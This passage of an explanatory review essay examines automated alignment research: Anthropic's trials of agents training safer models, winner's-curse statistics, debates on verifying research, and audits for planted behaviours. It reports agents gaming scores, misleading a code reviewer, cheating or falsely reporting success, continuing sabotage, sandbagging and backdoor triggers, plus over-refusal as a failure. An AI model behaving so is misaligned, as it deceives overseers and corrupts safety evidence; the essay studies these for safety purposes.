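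For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the best methods from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while all the human ideas averaged 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

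Chen and colleagues accept that this wasn't a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The costs support this division of labour. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding GPUs. Human researchers received $150 an hour, so an idea that took one of them eight hours cost $1,200.

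### Why the best score is too high

Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upwards. The highest score is partly luck, as it was for the best of the 20 equally good programs in the example about AI-written papers.

Suppose 160 methods all close exactly 50% of the safety gap, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Most methods will score between 47% and 53%, but the highest score will average about 58%, or 2.7 standard deviations above the true value. The agents would seem to have found an eight-point improvement when there is none. The excess grows slowly with the number of methods, from about 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 3.2 for a thousand.

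In practice some methods are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the methods' true quality also has a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner will on average score about 13.3 points above the mean, of which about 8.5 will be real and 4.8 will be luck. The search still finds a method much better than average, but anyone who quotes the winning score will overstate how good that method is.

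A fresh test removes this bias if it played no part in choosing the method, because the luck that helped a method win does not carry over to new measurements. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to pick among the leading methods before running the Petri audits, so the benchmark no longer gives an unbiased score for the methods they picked. The audits still give an unbiased score, because nobody used them to choose anything. In April, the agents could submit to the test server as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably also partly due to luck. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the method works.

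Audits of methods from different parts of the ranking suggest that the methods differ less than the highest scores indicate. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than a method near the middle of the ranking. The method near the bottom had a positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive than it was without training. Chen and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that the models had learned all the benchmarks could teach them, or that such small models could not become much safer. Luck in the benchmark scores may also have contributed. Only four methods were audited for each of two failures, which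 is too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Safeguards against luck and against gaming

Luck and gaming both raise a score above what a method deserves, but they need different remedies. Watching the agents doesn't reveal lucky wins, which can happen even when every agent is honest. A fresh test may not expose gaming if the same trick works there too.

| Safeguard in the August trial | Effect on luck | Effect on gaming |
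|---|---|---|
| Keeping test questions out of the agents' reach | None | Prevents training on the answers |
| AI monitor that reads the code before training | None | Blocks forbidden data and undisclosed steps |
| Several benchmarks with a geometric mean | Small | Gives no credit for a trick that works on only one |
| Hidden benchmark | Removes the bias, until someone uses it to choose a method | Exposes tricks that work only on the known benchmarks |
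| Petri audit after the choice | Removes the bias | Exposes tricks that fail in open conversation |
| Review of the agents' records | Catches deliberate re-runs | Catches cheating that the records reveal |

After the runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

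The most common form of cheating was therefore an attempt to benefit from luck. Banning re-runs is sensible, but honestly trying 150 different methods produces much the same bias, which only a fresh test corrects.

The 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor caught, so the true share may be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or select its results more skilfully.

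Using several benchmarks was important. When a team of agents worked on only one prompt injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. But the method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so someone who relied on that benchmark alone would have concluded that it worked in general.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the winners' average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

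### Damage that the safety scores miss

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing almost every request. In those single-benchmark runs on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the safety gap on average, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. Without the refusal check, the agents would have appeared far more successful while producing much less useful models.

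The same conflict appeared when twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best accepted method scored 21.6%, while the best rejected one scored 48.0%. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had made the model refuse too much. The best accepted method only just passed, and it too seemed to make the model slightly more likely to refuse than it was before training.

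Checks on general ability had a similar weakness. In the ten main runs, Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following was clearly below its original level. The instruction-following check used 200 test prompts, so it could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, but all scored lower on instruction-following than the untrained models, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

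None of those drops was statistically significant on its own, but ten declines out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The check could rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. The revised paper adds the word "largely" to its claim that the methods preserve general ability.

### A weaker model training a stronger one

The small models in the main runs were much less capable than the agents training them. To align their successors, AI systems will have to work on models at least as capable as themselves. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

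Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, and used only about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But that procedure must address many problems besides the ten failures Sonnet 5 worked on, so the ratio doesn't compare two ways of doing the same job.

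The 65% is also less secure than the results for the small models, because it is a score on Petri audits, the same measure Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. It therefore includes any luck that helped the best of 50 attempts score highest, and any habits that this particular auditor happens to score well. Chen and colleagues did reject data that made the model refuse too much or recognise more often that it was being tested. An audit by a different method, not used in the search, would show how much of the improvement remains.

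### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic designed both trials and used its own models as the researchers, the monitors and, in the August audits, the judges. It has published code for both, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. The Decoder's article is a critical account of the April results and contains no new experiment.

There is separate evidence that research agents game their scores. *To Train or To Game* discusses a test in which agents trained models for a set of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, but was repeatedly penalized for gaming. The best run that followed the rules, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored lower, not far above what good prompting could achieve without training.

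*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) introduced HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate score gaming in a piece of work. Current agents did not do this well enough. This is a reason for caution about the 2.4% figure from the August trial, which depends on an AI monitor, although that monitor could also read the agents' reasoning.

*Aligning Autoresearch* also studied how people and agents create benchmarks together and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. But in the August trial, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The findings are compatible because the August agents had to raise a score that people had already defined, whereas someone who creates a benchmark has to decide what the score should measure.

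OpenAI has reported progress on research agents but no comparable trial on alignment. It says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects such systems to help with alignment, but people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

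### Work that the trials did not test

The trials give good evidence that agents can make progress on alignment tasks that can be graded by outcome, when experiments are short and the final test is new to the agents. Hundreds of failed methods used few resources and harmed nobody. The August results on hidden benchmarks and in audits also make it unlikely that the gains came only from luck or from tricks specific to the known benchmarks.

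The trials are weaker evidence about failures that take longer to appear. Each method in the August trial trained a small model for half an hour, so an agent could try many ideas in two days. Some failures may emerge only when a model works on its own for days, and measuring those reliably could take many long runs. Chen and colleagues expect alignment on such long tasks to improve more slowly than general capability, which gets feedback more easily. They also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo.

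A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, leaving the agents with nothing to improve. People did much of this preparatory work for the August trial. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to confirm that the answers were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. Wen and colleagues expect designing such evaluations to replace inventing methods as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

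In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought distinguishes experiments from *direct* work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned, and *conceptual* work, which improves people's understanding of what to aim for and how to measure it. The April trial was experimental, and the August trial combined experiments with direct work. Before the agents started in either trial, people had done the conceptual work by deciding what counted as success.

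*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes testing agents on less well-defined work by giving them the notes, code and meeting records from part of a completed project, then comparing how they continue it with what the human researchers did. This could test whether an agent notices that an approach has failed or chooses a sensible next experiment, which a benchmark score measures only indirectly. However, if an agent did something different from the researchers, someone would still have to judge whether it had made a mistake or found a better approach.

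## Arguments about whether alignment research can be checked

When there is no score for an AI system's answer to an alignment question, people have to judge the answer themselves. Researchers disagree about how well people can do this. They have had little to measure so far, so they mostly argue from analogy, counterexample and probability.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

In 2022 OpenAI planned to build AI systems that do alignment research, while its human researchers spent more and more of their time reviewing the results. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) justified the plan by a belief that evaluating such research is "substantially easier than producing it". Jan Leike, who wrote it with two colleagues and now works at Anthropic, defended the belief at length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His argument is roughly this:

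1. In most fields, judging work takes far less effort than producing it.
2. Alignment research is probably no exception.
3. So people can get much more of it done if AI systems produce the research and people concentrate on judging it.

Leike argues that work can be easier to evaluate than to produce. Football crowds can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. His closest comparison to alignment research is with papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. AI can also help people evaluate work. In an OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms.

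Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree 62.5% of the time. With the same acceptance rate and 77% agreement, one committee would still reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong judgment, as AI judges often did on mathematics problems. Leike acknowledges that the figures concern only whether a paper gets into NeurIPS, and that people dispute whether such papers advance knowledge.

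One of his examples suggests when the first premise fails. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement works, or even whether it contains what the label says, and the market is full of bad ones. Alignment research may have a similar problem. A reader can see that a paper is clear and that its code runs, but may have no way to tell whether its method would keep a much more capable system honest.

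Leike has a good answer to the claim that people can't recognise good alignment research. If they can't, then a human who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody else, and research without AI would be in trouble too. So anyone who expects people to solve alignment without AI should also expect them to recognise a solution.

People who can recognise good human research might still misjudge research from an AI system trained to impress them. A commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that rewarding research for looking promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Leike grants that developers can optimise too hard for any measure of research quality, but he expects some measures to stay useful for a while before that happens.

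### The halting program

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the general principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that people get this intuition from problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords, where answers are easy to check. Checking may well be easier than solving for such problems, but that is little evidence about others.

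His counterexample concerns whether a computer program *halts*, meaning that it eventually stops running. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as "print the number 1, then stop", but verifying that an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer correctly for every program. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow or never.

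The best reply came from a commenter under the post, who pointed out that nobody has to verify an arbitrary program. Suppose a user asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Many programs obviously halt, including any simple list of instructions with no loops, so the user can reject this program and insist on one of those or ask for a proof.

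Leike had stated the same rule for research, that people should discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate. If an AI system writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, and can't give evidence that the number is prime, he would throw the code away even though the AI may be right.

Another example from the discussion shows that the difficulty of checking an answer can depend on what the producer supplies with it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that the result is a product of exactly two primes is very hard for someone who doesn't know them. If the producer supplies the primes, the check is easy. The primes are a witness in McConnell and colleagues' sense, and a user can refuse any answer that comes without one.

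Refusing to use unverified work lets fewer false positives through but rejects more correct results. That is a good trade when new candidates are easy to produce. But some research questions may have no answer that people can verify, and anyone following this rule would then have no answer to use, while less cautious competitors would use the unverified one.

The rule also works only if reviewers know when they have failed to verify something. A user can tell when a program is baffling, but a reviewer who reads a persuasive paper with a hidden flaw believes the check succeeded. Leike describes a case in which someone plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would read the training code and find nothing wrong.

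Much of the argument under Wentworth's post was about such hidden flaws. One commenter had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The commenter found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone pointed them out, and argued that AI reviewers could do this. The reply was that nobody would notice the examples that fooled everyone. Another participant said that before people rely on a system, they need to know that no problems remain, which is much harder to verify than a problem someone has pointed out.

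In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth believes a lot depends on which of them is right. If Christiano's view were true, he writes, delegating work would be viable in a deep and general sense.

### Research that people can test and research they can only discuss

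Some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, so a single verdict on whether it can be checked would be a mistake. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by the tools people have for evaluating it.

| Type of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-driven | They see whether a score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
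| Empirical | They run experiments and test the predictions of each explanation | Working out how a network represents a concept |
| Conceptual | They think about it and argue | Deciding which dangers a safety plan must cover |

Whether a question can be checked can change over time. Researchers once had little more than theory about AI systems that deceive the people training them, but they can now test some of that theory with experiments.

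Carlsmith argues that people have judged research well where experiments or proofs could settle disputes, as in physics and biology, and less well in philosophy, futurism and politics, where disagreements can last indefinitely. A lot of alignment research resembles the sciences, so he expects people to be able to hand much of that part to AI systems. Those systems could then help with conceptual work by running huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate it. They might test which kinds of AI assistance help people reach the right answer, or learn to tell from a model's internal workings whether it is being honest.

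The argument is weakest where it moves from experiments to conceptual questions. To test whether a method helps people judge conceptual arguments, researchers need conceptual questions with known answers, which Carlsmith admits are hard to find. They could develop the method on chemistry questions instead, but it might then fail on alignment questions without anyone noticing.

Empirical research also depends on judgement more than the table suggests. The laboratory test of the enzyme YciO detected a real activity, but the researchers drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who knew the enzyme could correct them, and further experiments could confirm the correction. Carlsmith can therefore still be fairly optimistic about this type of work.

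He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without a major conceptual advance. But he thinks showing that such a system is safe would be partly a conceptual task, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

### Checks that are unsafe to run

A claim can have an obvious test that nobody should run. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes the following argument:

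1. The most direct test of whether a very powerful AI system is safe is to deploy it where it could do great harm and see what it does.
2. If the system is unsafe, the test itself may be a catastrophe.
3. Safer tests measure something else, which may not predict what the system would do after deployment.
4. So alignment research may lack feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

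Griffin compares this with testing a drug. Giving the drug to patients is informative, but a patient may die before the doctor learns that it doesn't work. Testing it in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

Research on making AI more capable is easier to check than alignment research. It may be hard to tell whether an idea is good, but a good one eventually raises benchmark scores or profits, and a bad one mostly wastes money. Griffin therefore worries that AI systems will speed up this research more than alignment research. He claims only that the feedback needed to build more capable systems is fairly safe to collect, not that the systems are safe to build.

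The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with code. Leike considers a program that might contain an exploit for escaping the isolated machine it runs on. A reviewer can't test the program by running it, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a well-hidden flaw. Security researchers don't have this problem with ordinary exploits because they can rely on their isolated machines to contain them.

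Drug companies move in stages from lab dishes to millions of patients, and AI developers could be equally gradual. They could give a new system minor jobs and little access, then expand both as it behaves well. This is far safer than deploying it everywhere at once, and it would catch many failures. However, good behaviour in minor jobs is direct evidence only about minor jobs. At some point, developers would have to give the system its first chance to do irreversible harm, and they would be relying on a prediction about how it would behave. Griffin regards the main question as whether people can find alignment tasks with safer feedback, and leaves it open.

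### How a safety assessment could be wrong

The most detailed case for pessimism is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, also of the UK AI Security Institute. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. At every step, the agents and people produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new system is safe to deploy. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the system and use it to help align its successor.

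If the researchers fail to align the new system and know that they have failed, they can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with assessments that are wrong but convincing, which are surviving false positives of the most expensive kind. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents. Their argument has three premises:

1. A safety assessment depends on *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
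2. Agents trained on human judgement will make mistakes on these tasks, and people will tend to miss them.
3. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here a dangerous system may be in use before anyone finds them.

They conclude that honest agents and careful reviewers could still declare a dangerous system safe.

The history of physics supports the first premise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics could tolerate this error for decades, and it didn't stop anyone from running the next experiment.

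Nobody can safely observe how a future system behaves when it could cause a disaster, so researchers measure substitutes such as honesty in tests, signals inside the network, or the behaviour of weaker models. Anthropic's August trial, for example, measured how small models behaved after half an hour of training. Even if the measurements are right, someone has to judge how much they reveal about a far more capable system working alone for weeks, and there is no benchmark for that judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow when agents start inventing the measures themselves, because a flaw in a measure affects every later study that tries to improve results on it.

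Training an agent on reviewers' verdicts can leave only the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain an obvious error and another 20 a subtle one. Reviewers catch all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, so they accept 20 of the 120 flawed papers, a false accept rate of 17%. Training on their verdicts then teaches the agent to stop making obvious errors. The number of flawed papers falls from 120 to 20, but reviewers accept all 20, so their false accept rate rises to 100%.

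If the agent learns to disguise 30 of the obvious errors and avoid the other 70, 50 flawed papers get through, and the reviewers see no difference between this agent and the one that improved honestly. In experiments with faulty checkers, some models learned to exploit the fault, while a model trained on MBPP's weak tests did not. Which outcome to expect in alignment research is an open question that reviewers' verdicts alone can't answer.

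**Unfamiliar errors.** An agent that builds a test for hidden goals might name the file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example because a human researcher would be unlikely to make the mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it. Less visible leaks are also possible, since models can recognise who wrote a text from clues that people overlook. Reviewers could easily correct many such errors if they knew to look for them.

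Reviewers will also have less time for each paper if agents write papers faster than people do. Eventually, a method for aligning a system much more capable than any human may rest on concepts that humans can't follow. Refusing such a method would be safe in itself, but it might leave the people in charge with no method at all.

### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Studies that are each sound can still add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new system has no hidden aims. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all mislead together. The paper gives no figures for how large this effect could be.

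Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous before it is studied, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a safe system always gets a reassuring result and a dangerous one gets a reassuring result half the time. Each reassuring study then halves the odds of danger. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the odds to 1 to 4,096, a risk of about 0.02%.

Now add a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is wrong, in which case they come out reassuring whether or not the system is dangerous. Of 10,000 cases that fit this description, these would pass all ten studies:

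| Case | Number | Pass all ten studies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe system | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Dangerous system, assumption right | 1,800 | about 2 |
| Dangerous system, assumption wrong | 200 | 200 |

About 202 of the 8,202 that pass are dangerous, so the risk is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than if the studies were independent. Averaging the two possibilities, 90% of 0.02% plus 10% of 20%, gives 2.0%. This is a little too low because ten reassuring results in a row are more likely if the assumption of independence is wrong, so seeing them raises the chance that it is wrong from 10% to about 12%.

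Whether the studies are independent or share an assumption can change the decision. If wrongly deploying a system did 1,000 times as much harm as rightly deploying one did good, the threshold rule would require the risk of wrongly deploying the system to be below about 0.1%. Ten independent studies would easily be enough to meet that threshold. If the ten studies shared the assumption, they would justify deployment only if developers were about 99.7% sure the assumption was true.

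More studies of the same sort barely reduce the risk. An eleventh would lower it from 2.46% to 2.45%. A study that also halves the odds but doesn't rely on the assumption would lower the risk to about 1.2%. A research programme that can produce papers easily should therefore focus on finding and testing the assumptions they share.

The result also depends on how the assumption fails. Suppose a wrong assumption made each study equally likely, at random, to come out reassuring or alarming. Ten reassuring results would then be strong evidence that the assumption was right, and the risk would be only about 0.03%. The danger comes from failures that make every study come out reassuring, such as when a model recognises a test and behaves well on it.

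Nobody has a list of the shared assumptions. Agents may share weights and training data, reviewers may share biases, and whole fields share methods. Kohli found that AI judges share many of their mistakes.

Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal that their errors are connected. Suppose each of three studies has an even chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong ones is always zero or two. Learning that one study is wrong doesn't change the odds for either of the others, but knowing whether two of them are wrong is enough to work out whether the third is. Errors can also become connected suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

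Developers could avoid some of this by basing the assessment on a few key papers. But if an agent chose the papers, developers would have to trust its judgement on another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, deciding which papers matter.

### Human error, small steps and early warnings

Human researchers also choose poor measures, write to please reviewers and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and claim only that such errors will be harder to find when AI does the research. One of their stronger reasons is that copies of one model are likely to share more mistakes than people with different educations and careers. They also expect AI errors to be unfamiliar, but this seems a less lasting problem because reviewers can learn what to look for. Carlsmith adds that people often have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and less reason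 to believe this of an AI system.

AI research also has advantages. Agents can leave complete logs, which made flawed projects much easier to detect in Luo and colleagues' experiment, and people can easily have an agent repeat a study under a different assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could contain more errors after human review, and they don't compare the error rates of human and AI alignment research.

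Another reply is that developers don't have to get everything right at once. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike argues that they can adjust their safeguards incrementally as models improve. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, people may notice a mistake while they can still correct it.

How much this helps depends on how many mistakes people catch in time. Suppose there are ten generations of systems, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of being dangerous despite a good assessment. The chance that at least one is dangerous is about 22%. If people discover and undo nine out of ten such mistakes before serious harm occurs, the chance that at least one goes uncorrected falls to about 2.5%. Small steps give people more opportunities to catch a mistake, but they also require more assessments, each of which could be wrong. Under the plan Bowkis and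 colleagues describe, a system with an unnoticed flaw would help assess its successor.

Failures in current models provide early warnings. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to reveal their intentions in their reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Developers can therefore study these failures and try to correct them while the stakes are low.

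These rates were measurable because the tasks were impossible, so any claim of success had to be false. That method doesn't work for a question such as whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a large one. Developers might also train away the visible failures and leave the hidden ones, as in the example of the 1,000 papers. Leike concludes that good results on current systems don't guarantee success on hard problems, though failure on these easier ones would have been a bad sign.

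### What argument can establish without measurement

Wentworth's halting program is a counterexample to the claim that verification is always easier than generation, so it refutes that claim without any data, however many easy cases there are. Leike's examples still support the weaker claim that verification is often easier, but they don't show whether alignment research is one of the exceptions.

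An argument can also show that a kind of failure is possible and identify the quantities that determine its probability. In the example of the ten studies, the final risk is 0.27% if the shared assumption has a 1% chance of being wrong, and 11% if that chance is 50%. That chance can't be calculated, and an expert who estimates it is doing another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues therefore give good reasons to distrust a very low estimate of risk, but their argument doesn't show that automated alignment research will probably fail. Carlsmith, who takes many of the same problems seriously, thinks people have a real chance of automating the research safely.

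For a decision about deployment, showing that a failure is possible may be enough. Leike himself puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a new system is aligned well enough. A developer who accepts this can't dismiss the argument about shared assumptions just because nobody has proved the assumptions wrong. The developer needs evidence that they are right, or a way to use the system that would limit the harm if they are wrong.

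Some of the missing quantities are measurable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help. This would measure the false accept rate for errors the first team thought of, but the rate for errors nobody has thought of could be much higher.

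## Which alignment research tasks meet the criterion

AI systems can safely get a lot wrong in some kinds of alignment research but not in others. The table lists eight tasks, roughly from easiest to hardest to check. No study has compared all eight, so the entries are inferred from the evidence about each kind of check.

| Task | Candidate | Available check | Errors likely to survive | Harm if someone believes one |
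|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for planted flaws | A named flaw | Compare it with the record of what researchers planted | Few, if the answer is specific | Small, unless people assume the searcher finds natural flaws equally well |
| Finding inputs that make a model misbehave | An input and the model's response | Run the input again and read the response | Accidents that look deliberate | Small: wasted work or the wrong fix |
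| Improving a score on hidden tests | A training method | A fresh test | Tricks that work on both tests | Moderate: a method that fails in use |
| Writing experiment code | A program and its results | Tests, a second run, code review | Poor design choices and missing steps | Moderate: a false finding that others build on |
| Proposing what a model's internal features mean | A label such as "deception" | Predict when the feature will be active | Labels that fit a writing style instead of the concept | Small for a lead, large for a claim that a model is honest |
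| Proving a property of an AI system | A formal statement and its proof | A proof assistant, and people who read the statement | Statements that leave out the danger | Large, if people take the proof as a guarantee of safety |
| Judging whether a test measures what matters | An argument | Expert criticism, trials on models with known flaws | Assumptions that all the experts share | Large: it misleads every study that uses the test |
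| Writing an overall safety assessment | A probability that a system is safe | Outside review | Dangers nobody looked for | Possibly catastrophic |

### Failures found and failures not found

If an AI system reports that a certain prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions, anyone with access to the model can send the prompt again and read the response. Responses vary, so the tester may have to send it ten or twenty times to see how often the failure occurs, but a false report wastes only a few minutes.

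Automatic scoring is less reliable than reading. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple scorers of this kind flag 90% of real jailbreaks and 30% of harmless responses. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, such a scorer reports 330 successes, of which 45 are real. Someone who reads all 330 at a minute each will find the 45 in five and a half hours.

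The errors do more damage when nobody reads the responses and the count itself is the result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight scorers to the same 1,040 responses and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 responses. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that people had identified, so a person who read only those 112 would have found most of the successes.

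Scorers can also make a model look too safe. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Replaying an input shows that a model misbehaves but not why. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs designed to tempt them into sabotage. It attributes many of these cases to overeagerness, including excessive role-playing. A developer who mistook overeagerness for a hidden goal might choose the wrong remedy, even though the failure was real.

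A report that no failure was found includes no input that someone could replay to check it. The UK AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage of research by any model it tested. It then gave the models work in which sabotage had already begun, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases. Repeating the first test would only have confirmed its result.

The same search for dangerous inputs can meet the criterion or fail it, depending on what people conclude from it. If an AI agent searches badly, developers can easily discard its false reports. But if they treat an empty search as evidence of safety, a search that finds nothing because it was done badly produces a false positive.

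### Auditors that look for planted behaviour

Researchers can test a search by running it on a model with a known problem. They train the model to misbehave in a particular way, keep this from the auditors, and count how often the auditors find it. Clean models show how often the auditors raise a false alarm. Four recent studies did some or all of this:

- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.
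- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave human auditors five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, or hiding their true abilities during tests.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models.
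- Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a small model to write insecure code only when the prompt suggested that it was working alongside other AI agents.

| Audit | Planted behaviour found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues: AI agent, ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: AI agent, best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |
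| Taylor and colleagues: people, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Treutlein and colleagues: a person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Wang and Mannby: AI says a hidden policy exists | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| Wang and Mannby: AI names the correct trigger | 9 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

Wang and Mannby's results show why a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. Their auditor nearly always said that a model had a hidden policy, so it flagged the bad model every time and the clean one almost as often. Its answers about the trigger were much more useful than the untestable claim that something was hidden, because a developer can check them by giving the model the same coding task with and without any mention of other agents. The study used only one trained model and one clean one, so the exact rates may not hold for other models.

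In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the people who prepared the models had given some of the benign ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had flagged all three benign models. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Developers may therefore be able to find out what a model can do without deciding whether it was sandbagging. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

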